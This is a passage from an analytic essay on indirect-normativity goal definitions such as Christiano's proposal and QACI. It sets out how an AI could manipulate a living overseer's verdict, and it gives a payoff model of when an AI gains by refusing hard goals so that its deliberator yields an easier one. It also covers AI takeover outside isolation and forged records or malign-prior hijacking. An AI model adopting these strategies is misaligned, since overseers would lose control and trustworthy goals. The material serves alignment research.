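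Christiano replied that he had in mind delegates very similar to the people who will actually exist. He worried that very alien people would be hard for the AI to reason about, might behave strangely, and would have preferences that are harder to satisfy by staying safe and keeping options open. He added that the AI would reason about future people only in the abstract and could not predict their particular statements. Making people choose among probability distributions should help, since they then can't select a future just because it contains a run of good luck. But preferring familiar delegates does not by itself keep the chain of delegation among them.

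Dai also asked how the AI could get advice for today's Ada from H_limit, who would be busy with her own life and problems. It could copy H_limit into a virtual environment and explain Ada's situation to the copy. But the copy would know that she wasn't in the real world, which is what Christiano had hoped to avoid.

In Christiano's answer, each person says only what she wants her own future to look like, much as she would instruct her AI, so nobody has to evaluate a distant person's situation. Suppose Ada in thirty years asks for a new dam, and the AI cannot build one because it failed to gather the resources earlier. Under the definition, this failure counts against the earlier plan, so the AI today looks for a plan that would let it meet her request. Ada doesn't have to know that her disappointment has this effect.

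Christiano conceded that this can't work in its strong form, because people may grow wiser and realize that something in their past was bad. Suppose Ada realizes in year thirty that her AI made a serious mistake in year two, and she has a daughter born in year five. If she reports the mistake, the AI will prefer a future in which it never made it, and her daughter may never be born in that future, so Ada has a strong reason to say that all is well. Christiano said it was not really clear how to handle this.

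More generally, people might look for signs that a possible future is their own and prefer it to all others. The AI could then not learn from them that another course would have been better, and it would lose its incentive to gather resources for them. One remedy would be to let people judge only the world they live in, but the AI could then get a good judgment by making them easy to please. The proposal separates the people who judge a future from the people who live in it to prevent this. Christiano thought that many other approaches to defining values had the same problem in a worse form, and that some seemed to avoid it only because they were vague about what "values" meant.

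## Whether the AI can influence the answer

The AI can influence the delegates in Christiano's later proposal, because they live in futures it helps bring about. It has no such influence over the person who answers in Christiano's 2012 program or in QACI. A deterministic program without inputs has only one possible output, just as there are 168 primes below 1,000 whatever anyone does. Leake makes the QACI program deterministic and has it ignore all input so that the AI cannot change its true result.

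The argument applies only to an AI that pursues the true output itself, rather than an announcement of it. An AI that would benefit from a 169th prime could still bribe a mathematician to announce one. If the AI's score depends on an announcement, such as a number that a checking program displays, it has an incentive to tamper with the announcement, and an exact definition doesn't remove that incentive. An AI that pursues the output itself also has no reason to deceive itself about Ada's verdict, because a wrong belief would lead it to actions that score worse by the real verdict.

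### What the AI can do to a living person

If the designers ask a living Ada, the AI can profit from changing her mind, and the direction it pushes her in can depend on an accident of measurement. *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, a post on this problem, describes the usual failure. An AI with the task of satisfying human preferences treats its reward as a sum over all the goals u that a person might agree to:

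R = Σ A(u) × u

Here A(u) is 1 if the person agrees that the AI should maximize u, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the AI can reach a score of 0.9 if Ada agrees to keeping the dam and 0.5 if she agrees to replacing it. It then gains 0.4 by talking her into "keep". If the designers double every score for replacement, the AI can reach 1.0 that way, so it now gains 0.1 by talking her into "replace". The doubling doesn't change the ranking of the replacement plans, so an AI that knew Ada's verdict and couldn't influence it would act the same on both scales.

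If the output is fixed, each A(u) is a constant, so the scale affects only how the AI hedges while it is unsure which goal is Ada's.

### An interval that ended before the launch

In QACI, Ada is a person at a desk, and the AI can't influence her because her week comes before its launch. If her week began on 3 March and the AI wasn't launched until 20 March, no message from the AI can reach her that week. The altered Monday in the calculation starts from the same past as the real Monday, so the AI can't have affected it either. Leake took this idea from PreDCA too.

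The AI in QACI never writes a question. The designers fix the first one, and each later question comes from Ada's previous answer. If the AI chose the questions, the date alone would not stop it from influencing the answer. A character in Leake's dialogue worries that the AI would ask whichever counterfactual question manipulates the user into a convenient reply.

Another character objects that people want an AI to follow their values as they develop, and that relying on a user in the past would lock those values in. The reply is that a reasonable person would ask for arrangements that let people keep reflecting and changing their minds, rather than for her current tastes to apply forever. She would want to fix only her deepest standards, so that nobody could turn her into someone who wants everyone to suffer. This is a good reply if Ada answers that way. But if her answer contains a mistake,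 the living Ada can't correct it after the launch, because she can't change a fixed answer any more than the AI can.

| What the AI might do | The designers ask a living Ada after the launch | The answer comes from a program without inputs, or from a week that is already over |
|---|---|---|
| Send Ada slanted reports | Can change her verdict | Changes only what the living Ada thinks |
| Write "keep" into the file for her reply | Can change the recorded verdict | Does not change what she answered |
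| Ask her a leading question | Can change her verdict | Impossible, because the AI does not write the questions |
| Be an agent that refuses hard goals | Can change her verdict if she hears of it | Can matter if the deliberator predicts it |

False records that someone makes for the definition to find are still a problem for QACI, but they can change only which record the definition picks out, not what Ada wrote. Armstrong's lottery gives less protection from the AI's influence than either fixed answer, because Ada lives in the same world as the AI, and anything the AI does apart from its hidden forecast may affect her.

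### Influence without contact

An AI that refuses hard goals may get an easier goal from Ada even if it sends her nothing. In the LessWrong discussion of Christiano's proposal, Wei Dai suggested that the AI might use acausal control to make the person in the program produce a definition that is easy to maximize. On further thought, he considered this a pretty strong argument against indirect normativity, whatever kind of object the person outputs.

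The AI can influence the answer through Ada's predictions of its behavior. Ada may use a model of the AI when she deliberates. If the model is accurate, its predictions match the AI's decisions, and Ada may choose the goal based on them. So when the AI decides how to respond to a hard goal, it also determines what Ada's model predicts.

This seems to contradict the claim that the output is fixed. A commenter on *Can you control the past*, an essay about decision theories, raises a similar objection about a deterministic AI that faces a copy of itself. If the AI's program will defect, any statement beginning "if you had cooperated" assumes a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. Likewise, if the AI's program will work on any goal, the sentence "if it refused, Ada would yield" describes something impossible.

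The objection shows that "influence" is hard to define here, but the danger remains. While the AI is deciding, it doesn't know which choice its program will make, and it has to compare the choices somehow. If its method counts Ada's yielding as a consequence of refusal, it may refuse. The output, though fixed all along, is then the one that a refusing AI gets.

An answer that Ada reaches in this way does not meet Armstrong and colleagues' definition of "uninfluenceable". The AI's choice is evidence about her answer, and the AI can make that choice because of what it indicates about her answer.

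An AI that counted only the physical effects of its actions would ignore the link, but Christiano's proposal can't use such an AI because the proposal relies on that link to reward good conduct. QACI seems less exposed because its AI receives a function that scores actions and can treat that function as given while it looks for a good action. But the formalization doesn't specify the AI's design, so it doesn't guarantee that the AI will reason this way.

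### When refusing pays

Suppose that Ada, left to herself, would set a hard goal, on which the AI can score 0.6. It could score 1.0 on an easy goal. The AI can either work on whatever goal it gets or work only on easy goals and score 0 on a hard one.

| The AI's policy | Ada predicts the policy and yields to a refusal | Ada does not predict the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Work on any goal | 0.6 | 0.6 |
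| Refuse unless the goal is easy | 1.0 | 0 |

Most real cases would fall between the two columns. Let a be the probability that Ada sets the easy goal when the AI is one that refuses, and b the probability that she sets it when the AI is one that works. Refusing then earns a on average, and working earns b + 0.6 × (1 − b). Refusing is better if:

a > 0.6 + 0.4b

If Ada's guess has no connection with this particular AI, a and b are equal and the condition can never hold. If her model of the AI is right 70% of the time, so that a is 0.7 and b is 0.3, refusing earns 0.70 and working earns 0.72. At 90%, refusing earns 0.90 and working earns 0.64. Refusing earns more once her model is right more than about 71% of the time. Ada can therefore have a rough idea of how AIs behave without giving this one a reason to refuse.

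Yielding makes sense for Ada once she is sure that the AI will refuse the hard goal. Suppose she values work on the hard goal at 10, work on the easy one at 3 and no work at 0. Setting the easy goal then gets her 3 instead of 0. She would do better if she never yielded and the AI knew it, because the AI would then get 0 for refusing and would work on the hard goal.

Ada also has the advantage of controlling the scale. If she limits the score for an easy goal to 0.5, an AI that refuses can never do better than one that works. However, the AI may also benefit from a policy of never backing down, and neither side moves first. Each has to predict a policy that depends on the other's prediction, and the payoffs alone don't determine which of them backs down.

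### Keeping the AI out of the deliberation

Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the discussion, answered Dai that the AI does not control the program if the program doesn't respond to it. He called this "a kind of reverse AI box problem". An AI box is meant to stop an AI's influence from getting out, but here the deliberators have to stop it from getting in. The program should take no input, and the deliberators inside it should not run the outer AI. They should not run any other dangerous AI either, so Nesov didn't regard avoiding the outer one as an additional problem.

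Christiano replied that the people in the program do let the AI into it once they are powerful enough, because that is how they control the AI. His number has to be higher when the AI acts well, so the calculation has to represent what the AI does.

The participants then distinguished two kinds of control. The AI is supposed to control the number by following Ada's verdict, but it should not control the people who decide what the number rewards. Ada can keep the two separate by reaching her verdict before she writes a formula that refers to the AI. She doesn't have to evaluate the formula, since it only has to define a number.

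One participant thought that Christiano saw this separation as a safety heuristic, which the people in the program might later modify or discard. Once they understood enough theory to do it safely, they might partly simulate the AI or reason about what it would do under various goals. Ada would certainly be tempted to do this, because a mistake in her formula could be disastrous and the obvious way to find it is to see how the AI responds. But if she then revises the goal because of what she sees, the AI's policy can affect the goal. If she stays blind to the AI's response to prevent this, she gives up her best test of the formula.

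### Whether blindness can last

In QACI, Ada can easily get a model of the AI, because her mathematics can use the stored observations and probably the AI's own code. In Christiano's program, she might have to reconstruct the AI first, but she could also come across it by accident if she simulates our world to find colleagues and lets the simulation run past the launch date.

A rule against running the AI's code would not be enough, because Ada could also arrive at an accurate view of the AI just by thinking about it. *Acausal normalcy*, which discusses how two parties could reach an agreement without communicating, argues that simulation is not the most efficient way to do it. Writing out arguments or formal proofs about each other takes much less computation and avoids the regress of each party simulating the other's simulation of it.

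She probably would not get far enough in one week at her desk to make refusal worthwhile, but she might well after centuries with unlimited computing power and a community of curious colleagues. Designers could make blindness easier by keeping the deliberation short, but they would lose much of the reflection they wanted a deliberator for.

Ada may also think about agents other than the outer AI. A later LessWrong post, *An argument against indirect normativity*, objects to Christiano's approach because of acausal threats and reports that he agreed the objection was serious. In an acausal threat, an agent that Ada knows only by reasoning about it would do something terrible unless she acted as it wished. The forum did not allow discussion of the subject, so the post doesn't give the argument, but Ada is an obvious target because she can model any agent she likes.

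One commenter on the post replied that the problem isn't specific to indirect normativity. The commenter thought a distant agent could use blackmail to take over any AI that reasons about such logical links, however its designers specified the goal, unless they had prepared for it. Even an AI that counts only physical effects would be at risk if it met agents that could make credible commitments. The commenter added that nobody yet knew how to describe a stable state in which blackmail doesn't benefit the blackmailer.

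Another commenter thought the deliberators would cope, because they can refuse to bargain with anyone until they are ready and can notice any problem that readers of the post can. This commenter thought it more plausible that the outer AI would have a faulty decision theory, lose such a bargain itself and in effect abandon the goal. Leake likewise hopes that the people in the QACI weeks will develop a decision theory that lets them stop worrying about hostile superintelligences.

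Refusing to bargain is a sensible rule for Ada, and it would also deal with an AI that refuses hard goals. But she has to follow it before she has the theory that justifies it, and she may have become convinced, perhaps wrongly, that a threat is real and that refusal will cost lives. Every colleague whose judgement affects the number also has to refuse.

### An AI built during the deliberation

With unlimited computing power, Ada could easily build a powerful AI without understanding it. She could run every program up to a certain length on a set of hard problems and keep the one that does best. If she then took its advice about the dam, its goals could shape the number, and the outer AI would pursue the result. A simulated Earth brings the same risk, because its inhabitants may build AIs of their own.

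Unlike living researchers, Ada has no competitors and can put the work aside for ten years to think. But nobody can switch off her computer from outside if she makes a mistake. Christiano's program therefore contains a version of the problem it is meant to solve, though under easier conditions as long as she is patient.

In QACI, the danger can also come from outside Ada's office, if somebody else launches a hostile AI during the interval. The designers may know that nobody did so during the real week, but in the calculated weeks Ada finds readable text where she expected noise, and what she does next could affect other people.

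If the chance of such a launch is 1 in 10,000 each week, independently of the others, the chance of at least one launch over the 5,200 weeks that make up a century of deliberation is about 41%. The weeks are not really independent, because they all start from the same Monday. The risk is tiny or large in every week, depending on how close any laboratory was to switching on such an AI that day.

This is a good reason to hold the interval long before anyone could build such an AI. The formula seems to allow this, since the designers can store the second set of observations and launch their own AI years later. Ada wouldn't know what people learn in the meantime, although she could learn some of it from the observations. If a hostile AI appears during one of the weeks, it has a motive to write the answer in her place. The preference for early matches helps only if Ada has already saved her answer.

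### The world outside the calculation

A fixed answer does not protect the physical world where the AI computes it. Nobody tells the AI in QACI that its mathematics describes the world it is in, and it has no goals about that world. Leake expects that the AI would take over the world for more computing power and kill everyone if it could, and that it might well destroy itself by accident in the process.

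This is why the scheme needs strict isolation until the AI returns its action. Leake also assumes that the AI values a high expected score for that action above everything else, so it won't sacrifice the score to use the action for a takeover. She admits that such an AI is still hard to build, but considers the task much narrower and better defined than building an AI that is safe in every respect from the start.

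A commenter on the dialogue pointed out that, under these constraints, the scheme probably wouldn't work at all without a strongly superintelligent AI. The commenter would prefer a system that starts working gradually and whose abilities people increase only as far as they need. Isolation is also harder to guarantee for a more capable AI. Designers could test their precautions on weaker systems, but success there would be only limited evidence that the precautions would work on the system they need.

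Isolation also ends when the designers' computer carries out the action. If the action launches a successor AI, as Leake expects, the successor has to operate in the world. From then on, people's safety depends on whether Ada's scoring function gave a low score to every action that would create a dangerous successor.

Christiano's number can depend on more of what the AI does. His AI may act in the world from the beginning, and Ada can base the number on everything it does, including what it does while still trying to work out what she wants. If it seized the world's computers to estimate the number more precisely, it could expect her to return a low number. But the AI has to foresee her disapproval early, when it has done very little of the calculation.

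## Whether the definition picks out the intended person and record

Christiano's program has to contain Ada, not something that only matched her typing while the instruments were running. QACI has to find the file on her disk, even though the same bits may also occur elsewhere. If either definition picks out the wrong thing, the AI still can't tamper with the answer, but the answer comes from a process that nobody chose.

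Both definitions cover every computable possibility and give more weight to simpler ones, which protects them from an ontology shift. In de Blanc's corridor, an agent that believed in four squares learned of a fifth, and someone had to translate its goal. If its goal had instead referred to all programs that could describe the corridor, weighted by simplicity, programs for four, five and five hundred squares would have been included from the start. The discovery would have changed the agent's beliefs, and its goal would not have needed translating. QACI's sum likewise includes worlds made of atoms, worlds made of quantum fields and worlds with laws nobody has thought of yet. As the AI learns more physics, it gets a better idea of which of these worlds contains Ada's disk.

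*orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change* calls for a goal that is right from a certain point onwards, instead of up to a certain point. A commenter on *The formal goal is a pointer*, a 2024 post in defence of QACI, draws a parallel with gold. Someone who has never heard of atomic numbers can still refer to it as the yellow metal that people have valued throughout history and that chemists call "gold". According to the post, if the description is wrong, the AI would notice that its designers had tried and failed to point at their values, and would then maximize whatever they had actually described.

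One critic in the discussion of Orthogonal's plan doubts that mathematics is a fixed reference point. The critic argues that people still disagree about its foundations, and that an AI's view of them could drift as its view of physics does. This objection seems weak here because rival foundations differ mostly over infinite sets, and what a given program prints if it stops is the same under each of them.

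### What the definition takes for granted

The search covers only computable worlds. Leake considers adding halting oracles, hypothetical devices that can determine whether any program ever stops, but leaves them out on the grounds that ordinary computation is enough to explain our universe. If that is wrong, the definition will still return an answer, with no error, from whichever computable world contains the blob most easily. That world may approximate ours closely enough to do no harm, or it may be entirely different.

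The designers also have to choose a prior and a universal machine, the idealized computer whose programs they measure. A translator can turn programs for one machine into programs for another, so switching machines changes the length of any description by at most a constant. A constant of 300 bits is tiny compared with a gigabyte, but it can change the relative weight of two hypotheses by a factor of 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, a post on prediction with the universal prior, raises the question of whether this free choice makes simplicity subjective. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* describes cases where an unlucky or adversarial choice of machine makes AIXI misbehave drastically.

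*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) discusses the usual answer, which is that the predictions from different machines converge as the data grow. That is reassuring for a forecaster who keeps receiving data, but a definition of Ada contains a fixed amount. The real Ada never received any of the inputs that come after it, and no further data can bring two machines into agreement about how she would respond to them.

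### Programs that match by accident

In the case that Christiano described in 2011, the shortest description of a person is a description of the whole universe. For Ada, this would be a program that computes all of history and prints what she typed. It reproduces the record perfectly but ignores its input. When the unlimited computer sends Ada its first result, the program will still print what the real Ada typed that afternoon, instead of a response to that result.

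Random inputs would help if physics is not deterministic. Suppose a quantum device makes 10,000 yes-or-no choices about what appears on Ada's screen, and her replies depend on them. The laws of physics don't determine those 10,000 bits, so a program that ignores its input has to contain them, while one that reads its input can get them from there.

The definition can also go wrong because of what the record leaves out. Suppose describing how Ada's convictions shift over many years takes 500 bits but makes two weeks of typing only 20 bits easier to predict. Omitting the description saves 480 bits overall, so the definition picks out a version of Ada whose convictions never shift, and that version then deliberates for a century. Brain scans reduce this danger, because a program that computes her nerve cells produces the slow changes from the same rules as the fast ones. According to a reply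 in *Human minds are fragile*, later ideas have mostly superseded the boxed-person model.

Researchers could study this failure by writing a small artificial agent with a slowly changing hidden state, recording it for a while, listing every short program that fits the record, and checking what those programs do after the record ends. The danger is probably modest if the shortest programs usually behave like the agent in situations the record never covered, but it is serious if they leave out the hidden state even when the record is long.

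Leake calls accidental matches in QACI "naive" mislocations. They include "boltzmann blobs", which are strings that happen to form at some random place, and decoders that extract the right bits from the wrong matter. She hopes they are not a huge problem, because the AI averages over all the scoring functions and the signal from the right ones should stand out against the noise.

That can work well even when the correct location has little of the weight. Suppose it has 5%, and a million wrong locations share the rest equally and score every action at random between 0 and 1. The wrong locations' combined contribution then varies from action to action by about 0.0003. Even among 10^100 actions, the one that benefits most would gain about 0.006 from it. If Ada scores one action 0.5 higher than another, she adds 0.025 to the difference between their total scores.

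But the noise would probably not be random. Where no Ada saves an answer, the search still returns whatever signed answers are easiest to produce, and these will tend to be short formulas. Because QACI rescales the answers, even a location with almost no answers counts at its full weight. A million wrong locations might therefore return the same simple function. That function changes nothing if it gives every action the same score, but if it gives the highest score to, say, the action with the most zeros, it has 95% of the weight and overrides Ada's answer. A search through tiny worlds could show whether wrong locations tend to agree, which matters more than how many there are.

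### Copies that somebody makes on purpose

An AI launched after Ada's week could fill its surroundings with copies of her file and with signed answers that suit its own goals, and the definition might pick out these instead of the originals. Leake calls such mislocations "adversarial" and expects them to come mostly from alien superintelligences and from AIs built on Earth, perhaps including AIs that QACI itself produces.

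The rule that favours early matches is the main defence, but it compares matches only for the same pair of decoding programs, and an attacker can make a copy that a shorter program finds. Suppose it takes 300 bits to specify Ada's disk, and the attacker builds a copy the size of a solar system that takes only 200 bits to specify. Each bit saved multiplies the weight by four, so the copy gains a factor of 4^100, or about 10^60. If Ada's file lies 10^50 steps after the first body of observations and the copy lies 10^60 steps after it, the delay reduces the copy's weight by a factor of only 10^20, so the copy still outweighs Ada's file by a factor of about 10^40.

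Other parts of the formula make the attacker's job harder. A world with a different string in the monument but the original still on Ada's disk could hardly have come from the same past, so the attacker would have to erase the original and every trace of it. QACI also requires the second body of observations to come after the blob, so the attacker needs a monument to those observations too. Signatures add little protection, since anyone who can run the hash can sign.

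The weight of late moments falls with the square of time because, in Leake's words, "at some point you just have to pick something", and the square is a simple choice that works. If the weight fell with the tenth power instead, the monument would lose a factor of 10^100 for lateness and Ada's file would easily outweigh it. The designers can adjust this defence, but they need to know how many bits it takes to specify a disk on Earth and the fewest bits an attacker could use. If the difference is a few dozen bits, a steeper fall would make late copies harmless. Nobody has published an estimate of either number for QACI.

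Copies of the file elsewhere in physical reality are harder to assess. Under the many-worlds interpretation, a distant civilization that uses a quantum random device to write a gigabyte of data writes every possible gigabyte, each in its own branch. Some of those branches contain Ada's exact file, although nobody there has heard of her. Leake lists as an open problem whether alien superintelligences could use this to forge any blob or observation and so capture the location, and asks for help from someone who understands physics better.

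The random blob gives Ada no advantage over such a forger, because her own device also wrote that particular file in only one branch in 2^n. Her advantage has to come from the observations. A device that writes bits at random produces a given gigabyte of text with a weight of about 1/2^(8 × 10^9). If real history leaves only one bit to chance in every eight-bit letter, it produces the same text with a weight of about 1/2^(10^9). The forger's weight is then smaller by a factor of 2^(7 × 10^9), which is too large for any number of devices that fits into a universe to offset.

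A cleverer forger would study how civilizations arise and use what it learned to generate plausible encyclopedias instead of random letters. The better its model, the smaller its disadvantage relative to history. It could also run many devices and put their output in conspicuous places. The worry is serious if an intelligent forger can produce records like ours about as easily as history does, and otherwise it is probably minor.

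Leake thinks it might help if the AI looked up observations piece by piece, or if the question were linked to the AI's own action. Leake and Persson considered tying the located files to the AI's code as it runs, but doubted that this would do much about the failures that worry them. They also wondered whether an AI with a utility function over worlds might disregard simulations that a hostile agent had hijacked, since the AI could influence little of the future from inside one. They did not see how to arrange this, or whether it would help.

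### Whether the universal prior can be captured

A hostile agent may not need to copy anything in our universe. In a 2016 blog post, Christiano argued that the universal prior is "malign", meaning that agents inside some of its hypotheses have a reason to influence its predictions and the means to do it. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) works through the argument in detail.

Several programs can predict what Ada will type next. One simulates her and her room, another simulates the whole Earth, and a third simulates the universe from its beginning. A fourth simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and report what she types. The universal prior gives shorter programs more weight, regardless of running time, and the fourth could be the shortest.

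Xu shows how an indirect program can be shorter than a direct one by inventing a version of the programming language Python in which every letter and digit outside quotation marks must be written ten times. Printing "Hello, world!" directly then takes 67 characters. Python also has a command that runs any text in quotation marks as ordinary code, and printing the same message with that command takes 66. The saving grows with every further letter of the program, so nearly all short programs will use the command. Any safety feature of the invented language is then lost, because the quoted code runs as plain Python.

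The inhabitants of a simple universe can work out that their world is part of the prior. A short rule, such as "read this cell at regular intervals", turns their universe into a prediction, so if they control the cell, they control the prediction. They would report Ada's typing correctly for as long as that increased the weight given to their prediction, then change the report when a decision they cared about depended on it.

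Xu argues that a program that predicts well and later turns hostile need not be longer than one that just predicts well, because nobody has to write the change of behaviour into it. The program specifies only a simple universe, and the inhabitants come up with the strategy themselves.

Xu also estimates that the rules of the Game of Life may take about 4 bytes in a favourable language, a starting pattern that could produce intelligent life perhaps 8, and a rule for reading a cell about 2. Allowing some margin, he puts a universe with such inhabitants at 10 to 1,000 bytes. The observations used for an important decision contain perhaps a million bytes, which leaves plenty of room for details that make a hostile universe fit them.

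Such agents also have to decide where to spend their effort, and *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* outlines how they might do so. They would sample civilizations, find the data to which each applies the universal prior, and weight each case by how probable their own universe is under that civilization's version of the prior and by how much they would gain from corrupting the result. Xu thinks they could ignore all but one in a million to one in a billion universes.

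Ada's deliberation would be a high priority for them. Xu mentions using the universal prior to construct a goal for the entire future, and expects that goal to represent the wishes of beings in some simulated universe. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a situation close to Ada's, in which a person thinks for a year in a sealed room while others use the prior to predict what she will say. Christiano had warned of the danger in 2011, in the case where an agent with far greater resources is simulating the person.

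Whether the simulators outweigh the real Ada depends on the lengths of the addresses, meaning the bits needed to locate a record within a universe. Suppose our physics and starting state take 1,000 bits to specify and Ada's keyboard takes another 400, for a total of 1,400. The simulators' universe takes 1,100 bits and the rule for reading their output takes 100, plus some bits to distinguish Ada's record from the others they imitate. If those take 120 bits, the simulators' total is 1,320 and they have 2^80 times the weight of the real Ada. If they take 250, the total is 1,450 and the real Ada has 2^50 times the simulators' weight. The argument's central claim is that "an important decision" may be a much shorter address than a position in space and time.

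### The replies to Christiano's argument

Some have replied that the simulators could not or would not influence other universes, because studying them would take vast computing power and rival groups with opposite aims might cancel each other out. Xu answers that the computing power needed is roughly fixed while the number of universes worth influencing is large, and that rivals could take turns, each acting in 1% of cases.

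nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?*, had never found the argument convincing. In the comments on that post, the dispute turns on a "gap" that the argument requires. The simulators must understand the prior well enough to control it with less power than someone would need to use it. A defender of the argument finds such gaps everywhere, since methods for solving the same problem differ enormously in efficiency. The same answer applies to Ada's case, because the simulators don't have to compute the prior. They only have to recognize people who are about to define a goal with it.

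In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) says he used to think that a sound method of reasoning could not be open to attack. If such a method gives serious weight to a simulation, he thought, perhaps people should too. He changed his mind in part because the universal prior does not include the assumption that a computer inside the world will use it. Under the prior, the data might just as well come from inside a star, so a hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that they come from a decision maker. The simulators' hypothesis needs fewer of these bits because the simulators care only about decision makers.

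In a comment that Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai suggests that the comparison is even closer, because the simulators could live under our own laws of physics with a different starting state and run a trillion copies of our world. Each copy would have about the same weight as the original, so the copies together could make up for a disadvantage of 40 bits.

Wyeth still doubts that the attack would succeed. The other universe has to be simple, produce intelligent life early (late dates take more bits to specify), have enough computing power and contain agents who care greatly about influencing other universes. He compares the argument to proving God's existence from the fact that one is a thinking being and not a rock, and guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice. He adds that someone who keeps making observations without seeing the simulators interfere should gradually stop believing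 in them.

That last point doesn't help a definition, since the record stops before the deliberation starts. A hostile program can match every recorded keystroke and then output anything for a thousand years, with no observation to refute it. A proposal in the comments on Wyeth's post fails for a similar reason. It limits the prior to programs of a certain length and running time and relies on a proven bound on the total number of mistakes. A sceptic replies that a hostile program can make its mistake at a critical moment, and says they might pay $400 for an explanation of why the bound rules this out. A time limit would also probably exclude the real Ada, because our own universe takes an enormous amount of computation.

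QACI penalizes running time only mildly. A universe that needs 10^100 times as many steps loses as much weight as one whose description is about 332 bits longer. This penalty might outweigh the advantage of some slow simulators, but not of one that saves 400 bits on the address.

Another commenter suggested leaving the matter to decision theory, since simulators have no reason to simulate an agent that refuses to do what they want. The reply was that the agent still needs beliefs to choose anything, and those beliefs come from the prior. The problem is worse for a definition, because the search selects the program with the most weight and there is no agent to refuse.

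Xu suggests making the choice of universal machine depend on historical details that are hard to simulate, so that nobody elsewhere can predict which one people will use. If the designers did this, it would remove the millionfold to billionfold advantage (about 20 to 30 bits) that simulators get by specializing, but a machine chosen by chance might be an unlucky one.

A reviewer of Xu's post thinks such patches miss the cause. The reviewer thinks any powerful AI is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, can reason about other universes and treats its hypotheses as direct predictions of its own inputs. A robust defence would have to change how the AI treats its hypotheses. QACI partly does this, because its hypotheses are about whole worlds instead of the AI's inputs. But it still needs a program that reads the blob out of a world, and simulators can make the blob easy to read in their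 worlds.

LessWrong's topic page *Malign Prior Arguments*, last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025. In one of them, Charlie Steiner accepts that the prior is malign but adds in the title that "It's not a big deal." Wyeth's post is the newest, and the question remains open. Writing a short program for a hostile universe would show that the danger is real, but hardly any method can prove that no such program exists. Designers who want assurance would do better to change the definition so that the outcome no longer depends on comparing addresses.

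### A cloud from nowhere

Even if the definition finds the right disk, it may not make the change the designers intended. Martín Soto's *Why are counterfactuals elusive?* grants that physics offers one kind of exact counterfactual, in which you replace a chunk of matter and let the laws run on. But suppose you replace a block of clear air with a rain cloud to find out how a picnic would have gone in the rain. The people at the picnic would be terrified to see a cloud appear out of nowhere, so you wouldn't learn how an ordinary rainy picnic would have gone.

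Sometimes you can insert the cloud while nobody is looking. More often, several physical changes fit the question and each disturbs something you meant to leave alone. Soto's other example is an election that Mr Smith might have won. QACI faces similar choices when it puts a question on Ada's disk:

| What the change covers | In the election | On Ada's Monday | What people might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
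| Only the final record | The vote count | The bits on the disk | Other records disagree with it |
| The events that produced the record | The ballots | The output of the random device | Voters don't recognize their own votes, or noise spells out English |
| The causes behind those events | The voters' opinions | Somebody's decision to send Ada a question | Nothing odd, but much else has to change too |

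The random device puts QACI in the second row, which is an improvement on a cloud from nowhere. But if the decoding programs change only the disk, the device's log may still show the old noise, which would put Ada back in the first row. The designers can reduce this risk by building a device that keeps no log.

Ada can find an event unbelievable even if it is possible. Without her instructions, she would sooner believe that Bob had swapped the file as a joke, and she might save a complaint as her answer. The designers need her to treat readable text as a question, as she agreed to, even in circumstances that would make most people stop and investigate.

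They could find out fairly easily how people behave. On one Monday in a hundred, chosen without Ada's knowledge, an assistant could put a real question in the file. The oddness of the situation is probably harmless if she and others like her reliably start working on the question, but it is a serious fault if they spend the week looking for whoever put it there. These rehearsals would also calm her on the real Monday, because she would assume the text was another rehearsal. But she might then work less carefully, or see no point in asking for calculations that only an unlimited computer could finish.

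Christiano's definition can also pick out a situation the designers did not intend. They imagine that Ada thinks for as long as she likes, but the record describes a woman in a closed room with a limited supply of food. If the shortest program that fits the record computes the room, then the definition changes only what appears on her screen, and she will be hungry within days. She could start a copy of herself in better surroundings, but she would have to do this before the food ran out. The designers could check beforehand whether a person in that room can write a program to do this within a week. If not, Ada will run out of food long before she has reflected for a hundred years.

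Soto concludes that matching people's everyday concepts to physical reality is the hard part. QACI avoids part of this problem by replacing a string of bits rather than the weather. Its designers still rely on an everyday concept when they assume that the woman who opens the file will think about the question as Ada would if a colleague had asked her.

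## Whether an AI can work out the answer

No AI could run the deliberation that defines Ada's answer, either in Christiano's program or in QACI, so an AI that pursues her answer has to estimate it.

The number of primes below 2^(2^100), the example in *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, shows how well such an estimate can work. By the prime number theorem, about one number in every ln N is prime near a large number N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Here that means:

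ln(2^(2^100)) = 2^100 × ln 2 ≈ 8.8 × 10^29

About one in 8.8 × 10^29 of the numbers below 2^(2^100) is prime. Dividing 2^(2^100) by its exact natural logarithm gives the count of primes to within about one part in 10^30, without testing any of the numbers.

Nobody knows a feasible way to work out whether the count is odd or even. The known methods would take a number of steps with more than 10^29 digits. Until someone finds a shortcut, the only sensible estimate is a 50% chance of each.

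### Whether the verdict is more like the density or the parity

Ada's verdict on the dam could resemble either question. If the wall has a crack that will bring it down within five years, nearly any competent engineer would replace it, and an AI can predict her verdict without knowing much about her. If the two options are almost equally good, her verdict may depend on which report she happens to open first, and the AI's best estimate may stay close to 50% for each option.

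A long deliberation makes prediction harder if small differences grow. Suppose an error in the AI's picture of Ada doubles with every day she spends thinking. An error of 10^-15 reaches 1 after about 50 days, and a century has about 36,500 days. Errors in weather forecasts grow in a similar way, which is why nobody can forecast the rain on a particular day next year. Forecasters can still say that July in Paris will be warmer than January, because the seasons don't depend on such small differences.

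*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes what would make moral conclusions as predictable as the seasons. It compares all possible utility functions to a landscape, and the deliberator to a traveller who is looking for the highest point but might stop on a smaller hill. If the best view of ethics stands out clearly enough, nearly every traveller will head for it, wherever she started. According to the essay, this is possible but not certain enough to bet the future of sentient life on, though the deliberator's moral views might eventually settle.

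If Ada's views do settle, the result of a thousand years of thought could be easier to predict than the result of ten. An AI wouldn't have to follow each step of her thinking, just as you can predict that a marble will stop at the bottom of a bowl without tracing its path. There is little evidence about whether her views would settle. According to the essay, philosophers haven't even agreed on a method for ethics. This counts against there being an answer that everyone can recognize, although no philosopher has had a thousand years to look for one.

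### What a rough guess can do

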